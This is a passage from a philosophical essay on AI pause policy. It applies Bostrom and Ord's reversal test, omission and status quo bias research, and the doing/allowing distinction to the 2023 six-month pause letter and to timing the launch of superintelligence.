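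What counts as doing nothing can depend on how a law is worded. Suppose one country bans a kind of AI until its parliament votes to lift the ban, and another bans it for two years at a time, with a vote needed to renew it. After two years both parliaments want the ban to continue, so the second votes to renew it while the first does nothing. By Kamm's baseline, only the second now takes away Rosa's chance of a cure, unless we count the original vote as part of what the first parliament is doing. We should count it, because otherwise a parliament could make its ban easier to justify just by leaving out the end date. The judges in the Tindall case treated a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake the same way.

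## Would speeding up be as bad as slowing down? The six-month pause letter

People sometimes defend a baseline merely because it is the present state of affairs. This status quo bias could affect either side of the argument about slowing AI. An open letter of March 2023 is a good case for checking for it, because the signatories wanted a slowdown of a definite length, six months.

### What the signatories wanted

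The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and labs were to spend it writing shared safety rules with outside experts. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

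Roussel and colleagues report that no leading lab paused in response, although a survey found that about 60% of people supported the idea. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, but neither document obliged anyone to slow down.

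Calls for a slowdown have since become much more ambitious. The Statement on Superintelligence of 2025, which has 134,015 signatures, sets two conditions for ending its prohibition but no date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades and would mean forgoing some beneficial AI in the meantime. Some developers have also moved closer to the signatories' view. After a security incident in 2026, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*.

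### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias. They consider a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think the results would be bad overall, because cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so, but someone who rejects both changes must believe that people's current level of intelligence is about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless they can explain why it is best, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

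There is good evidence that people have this bias. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability, including the one they already had. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable supply that the other group had. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that most people in both groups happened to have the supply that suited them best.

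The test does not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, cars and doorways, so it is reasonable to oppose it without wanting everyone to be shorter. The test also does not count against people who would welcome the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should have less control over what their children are like. Bostrom and Ord note that he seems to think parents already have too much control, in which case he is not defending the status quo.

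Their *double reversal test* adds a second stage. Poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will slightly damage everyone's brain, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to pour new poison into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise above its old level in this case, it would also have been good to raise it with the therapy if there had never been any poison.

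### Putting the test to both sides

A signatory who thinks that a six-month delay would be good and that speeding AI up by six months would be bad is in Sandel's position. She thinks AI is moving too fast, so nobody can accuse her of favouring the present pace just because it is the present one. It is harder for her to explain why the delay should last six months. If AI were already six months behind, would she want another six? The letter says "at least" six months, which allows for that. A signatory who wanted exactly six would need a reason, such as an estimate of how long it takes to write the safety rules.

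Opponents of a pause can also pass the test if they would welcome faster progress, as Marc Andreessen would. The test is a problem for opponents who think both a pause and a speed-up would be bad, because they have to explain why AI is moving at about the right speed. That speed depends on how many chips manufacturers can make, how much investors will spend and how hard the labs compete, and nobody chose it by weighing cures against dangers.

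They could answer that competition finds a good pace by itself, much as evolution gave people hearts that suit the size of their bodies. But Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, which are not always the traits that make them happy. Similarly, competition rewards labs for what their customers will pay for, while much of the danger falls on people who are not customers.

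One common objection to the letter in 2023 was that the pause would change very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most people expected the labs to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big models anyway. People could call the pause useless for this reason without thinking that AI was moving at the right speed.

The double reversal test is less decisive for AI than for intelligence. Suppose a glut of cheap chips is about to make AI progress much faster, and governments limit training just enough to keep progress at its old pace. Two years later the glut ends, and if the limits stay, AI will advance more slowly than it did before the glut. Someone who would keep the limits has good reason to think they would have been a good idea even without the glut. But someone who prefers the old pace can say that governments should lift the limits,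 which is not absurd in the way that poisoning the water is.

### Keeping the level or keeping the speed

People who defend the present state of AI may mean its present level or its present speed of change. A pause keeps the level but changes the speed, and continued development by the labs does the reverse. Status quo bias could therefore lead one person to sign the letter and another to oppose it.

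We can apply the reversal test to someone who wants to keep AI at GPT-4's level. If models stronger than GPT-4 would be bad, would it be good for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 and return to its weaker predecessor? Someone who opposes both changes must explain why GPT-4's level is better than a higher or lower one. The best answer is that withdrawing a model disrupts people's work, while nobody knows what a stronger model will do. But this was a weak reason in March 2023, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter appeared. Few people could have depended on it yet, and its dangers were not much better known than those of its successor.

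The same test applies to a company that wants to keep its present pace. The company may say that it only wants to continue as before, but in AI that means making something new every few months. If it would also oppose doubling its pace because that would leave too little time for testing, it should explain why the present pace leaves enough.

### Reasons to oppose a change in either direction

There are sometimes good reasons to prefer the present course, or to treat a delay differently from an equally large speed-up.

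Waiting six months too long would be easier to correct than building a model that kills everyone, which would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Labs could resume training after the pause, although this would not bring back the people who died in the meantime. Opponents of a pause can answer that a temporary ban might become permanent, because nobody may ever be able to prove that a new model is safe. Even if they are right, this is an argument against a ban without an end date, and does not show that a lab would be wrong to pause voluntarily for six months.

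The disruption of changing course can also outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord mention the metric system, which is better than the American system of measurement but might cost the United States too much to adopt. *Pause For Thought* describes a possible drawback of pausing AI, often called compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance in one large jump afterward instead of gradually. Someone could therefore oppose a pause because of this jump and still think that speeding up would rush development too much. Bostrom and Ord think that people often exaggerate the disruption of a change, since a society goes through it once and then keeps the benefits. That reply is weaker for a six-month pause, whose benefits may not last either.

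Uncertainty is a reason to leave things alone only if bad surprises are likely to outweigh good ones. For AI, it is a much better reason to stay at the present level than to keep advancing at the present speed, because a lab that continues at the same speed soon reaches models that nobody has tried.

A promise can also make the existing schedule special. If a company has promised a hospital a model by June, it wrongs the hospital by delivering it in December, but not by failing to deliver it early, in January. If it has promised to complete certain safety tests first, it breaks its word by releasing the model before they are finished. Investors and customers may expect a new model in June without having been promised one, but then the company owes them much less.

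Finally, slowing down and speeding up may differ in who does the harm. Bostrom and Ord consider only whether the consequences are good, and set aside the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Like the ambulance driver with failing brakes, a lab can need a stronger justification for going six months faster than for going six months slower, even if the same number of people would die either way.

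### Launching now or waiting a year

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence today, with a 20% risk that it kills everyone, or wait a year while safety research lowers the risk to 18%. If the launch succeeds, it ends nearly all deaths from disease and old age. Suppose also that 2.5% of people die during the year of waiting. If developers launch now, each person has an 80% chance of surviving. If they wait, people have to live through the year and then survive the launch, and the chance of both is

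0.975 × 0.82 = 79.95%.

Launching now is better, but only just. With 8.2 billion people alive, the difference is about four million lives on average.

The figure of 2.5% follows from an assumption in Bostrom's 2026 paper that people have 40 years left on average, because 1 ÷ 40 is 0.025. This treats death as equally likely in every year of life, when in fact most people die old. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. The chance of surviving if developers wait is then

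0.9924 × 0.82 = 81.4%.

Waiting is now better by 1.4 percentage points, or more than 100 million lives on average.

More generally, let *r* be the risk of launching now and *d* the share of people who die during the wait. Waiting is better if it lowers the risk by more than

*d* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

With a risk of 20% and deaths at the current rate, the risk has to fall by about 0.6 percentage points to justify a year's wait and by about 0.3 points to justify six months. Supporters of a delay can use the same reasoning to decide how long it should last. Developers should wait as long as each further month lowers the risk enough to make up for that month's deaths. The letter was about models far weaker than superintelligence, so these figures do not show whether its six-month pause was worth it, but its signatories could have argued for that length in the same way.

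### What a real optimum looks like

Suppose developers plan to launch superintelligence a year from today, and someone says that launching a year earlier or a year later would be slightly worse. This could be correct, even though it looks like status quo bias. In the table, the risk falls from 22.5% today to 20% in a year and 18% in two years, and 2.5% of people die each year.

| Launch | Risk that it kills everyone | People alive at the launch, out of those alive today | Chance that someone alive today survives |
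|---|---|---|---|
| A year early | 22.5% | 100% | 77.5% |
| On schedule | 20% | 97.5% | 78.0% |
| A year late | 18% | 95.1% | 77.95% |

The planned date is best, and both alternatives come close. When outcomes change smoothly with timing, a small move away from the best date makes them only slightly worse. Someone who believes these figures can oppose both changes without bias, because the figures provide the explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for. But it would be suspicious to claim that a short delay and a short speed-up would both be disastrous. That is possible only if outcomes get much worse just before and just after the planned date, and few plans for AI are precise enough for anyone to know that.

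With deaths at 0.76% a year, the chances of surviving are 77.5%, 79.4% and 80.8%, so the launch should be later than planned. Anyone who still defended the planned date would need another reason, such as a promise.

The difference between doing and allowing harm also matters most when the options are nearly tied. In the original choice between launching now and waiting a year, 2.5% of people die during the wait. For every 100 people, launching now leads to an average of 20 deaths from AI. Waiting leads to 2.5 deaths from other causes and an average of 17.55 from AI, or 20.05 in total. If the developers kill the people who die from AI but only allow the other deaths, waiting is better once killing someone is more than about 2% worse than allowing a death.

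The result is different for a government deciding whether to order the wait. Ordering it would prevent the rescue of the 2.5, while doing nothing would only allow the deaths from AI. If a prevented rescue counts for more than an allowed death, the government has a reason not to intervene in the same case where the developers have a reason to wait. However, the developers may have no right to attempt a rescue with a 20% risk of killing everyone. If so, the prevented rescues deserve no extra weight. With deaths at 0.76% a year, the government should order the wait unless a prevented rescue counts more than about 2.8 times as much as a death it allows.

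### Harmful vaccines and other experiments

Psychologists have found that people often judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from inaction, a tendency called *omission bias*. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment that the two published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would make the child safer, yet most participants answered well below 9 in 10,000. These reluctant participants accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

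The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers told people that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias. But at least for one's own child, refusing a vaccine that halves the risk of death is hard to defend. The same child faces the risks of both the flu and the vaccine, so the parent is not protecting one person at another's expense.

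Omission bias is different from status quo bias, though the two often go together because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. In a 1992 study, Ritov and Baron told people that the status quo would change unless they acted to keep it. People then preferred to let it change. Later experiments, including some by Baron and Ritov, found that people are also somewhat attached to the status quo itself. Someone with omission bias might therefore accept a lab's decision to wait but object to a government moratorium, because the government has to act. Someone attached to the present level of AI might welcome both.

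Omission bias seems to be real but moderate. In a 1991 experiment by Spranca and colleagues, a tennis player hopes that his rival will eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Ten of the 33 participants thought it worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to say nothing when the rival chose it himself, and none thought the reverse. According to FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a 2020 study with 313 participants successfully repeated one of that group's experiments. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between judgements of action and inaction. The difference was larger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions. The paper also found some signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

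These experiments do not show that the doctrine of doing and allowing is a bias. Baron and Ritov call omission bias a bias because it keeps people from achieving their goals, and a parent who wants her child to live fails to achieve her goal if she refuses a safer option. But a driver who refuses to push a boulder onto one man to get two others to hospital may not have the goal of saving as many people as possible. He may think he has no right to use that man's life to save the others. Calling his refusal a bias assumes that only the number of deaths matters, which defenders of the doctrine deny.

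Surveys about AI rarely separate these possibilities. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), participants rated statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 to 7. Everyone judged a slowdown against the present pace, so we can't tell from the answers whether people favour that pace just because it is the present one. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that governments had already agreed on a six-month pause, and asking whether to cancel it. The other half would decide whether to start the same pause. If people mostly wanted to keep whichever policy was already in place, that would be evidence of status quo bias.

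### Does the wording change the answer?

In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, 72% of people chose the safe programme when they read that 200 of the 600 would be saved, but when they read that 400 would die, support fell to 22% and the majority chose the gamble. Kuehnhanss (2015) repeated the experiment in a study of policy decisions and found a similar reversal. Bostrom and Ord mention another experiment, in which both doctors' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer depended on whether they read how many patients survived or how many died.

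Supporters of a pause can say that waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, and opponents can say that the wait would lead to 62 million deaths. These claims can both be true, and judging a pause requires considering them together.

The wording may also affect whether people think anyone has done harm. Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, suggests that this explains the disease experiment. People who read that a programme will save 200 think of themselves as helping some people and merely allowing the rest to die, while those who read that 400 will die think of themselves as causing those deaths and gamble to avoid it.

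Kamm defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two claims. The first, which Colombo accepts, is that doing and allowing harm are not just losses and missed gains under other names, as her case of the five passengers who need protection from snakes shows. The second is that whether a choice does harm or allows it does not depend on how the choice is described. In the disease problem, the disease kills people however the programmes are worded, so whoever chooses a programme only allows deaths. Kamm thinks people should stop reversing their choices once they see this.

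Colombo rejects the second claim. Kamm decides which description is right by using her own account of the distinction, on which doing harm means intruding on what belongs to another person. But philosophers are supposed to build such accounts from people's intuitions about cases, so Kamm cannot use her account to dismiss the intuitions that conflict with it.

Colombo is right that people's classifications depend on wording, but that does not show that no classification is right. The tests of Foot, Quinn and Woollard all give the same result as Kamm's for the disease, and philosophers developed them from cases such as the boulder, where choosing between "save" and "die" changes hardly anyone's judgement. We can reasonably use an account that works in clear cases to correct our reactions in confusing ones. Colombo also thinks we can generally trust our intuitions outside borderline cases.

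In a later article, *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, Colombo (2024) calls the distinction a heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging quickly. People say someone did harm when that person's behaviour departs from what they consider the normal course of events. In everyday life, this usually identifies those who meant harm or broke an accepted rule. The heuristic works less well when a case is unfamiliar, people know too little about it, or accepted rules conflict. Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinions also affect whether they say someone did harm or allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2020 study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues with a similar finding about the care of dying patients.

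A six-month pause on AI is unfamiliar, and the phrase leaves out most of the information needed to classify it as doing or allowing harm. Someone who hears it may imagine researchers deciding to wait, or inspectors shutting down a laboratory against its will. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a voluntary pause but were prepared to accept an enforced one, so two people could disagree about whether the pause would do harm simply because they were imagining different kinds of pause.
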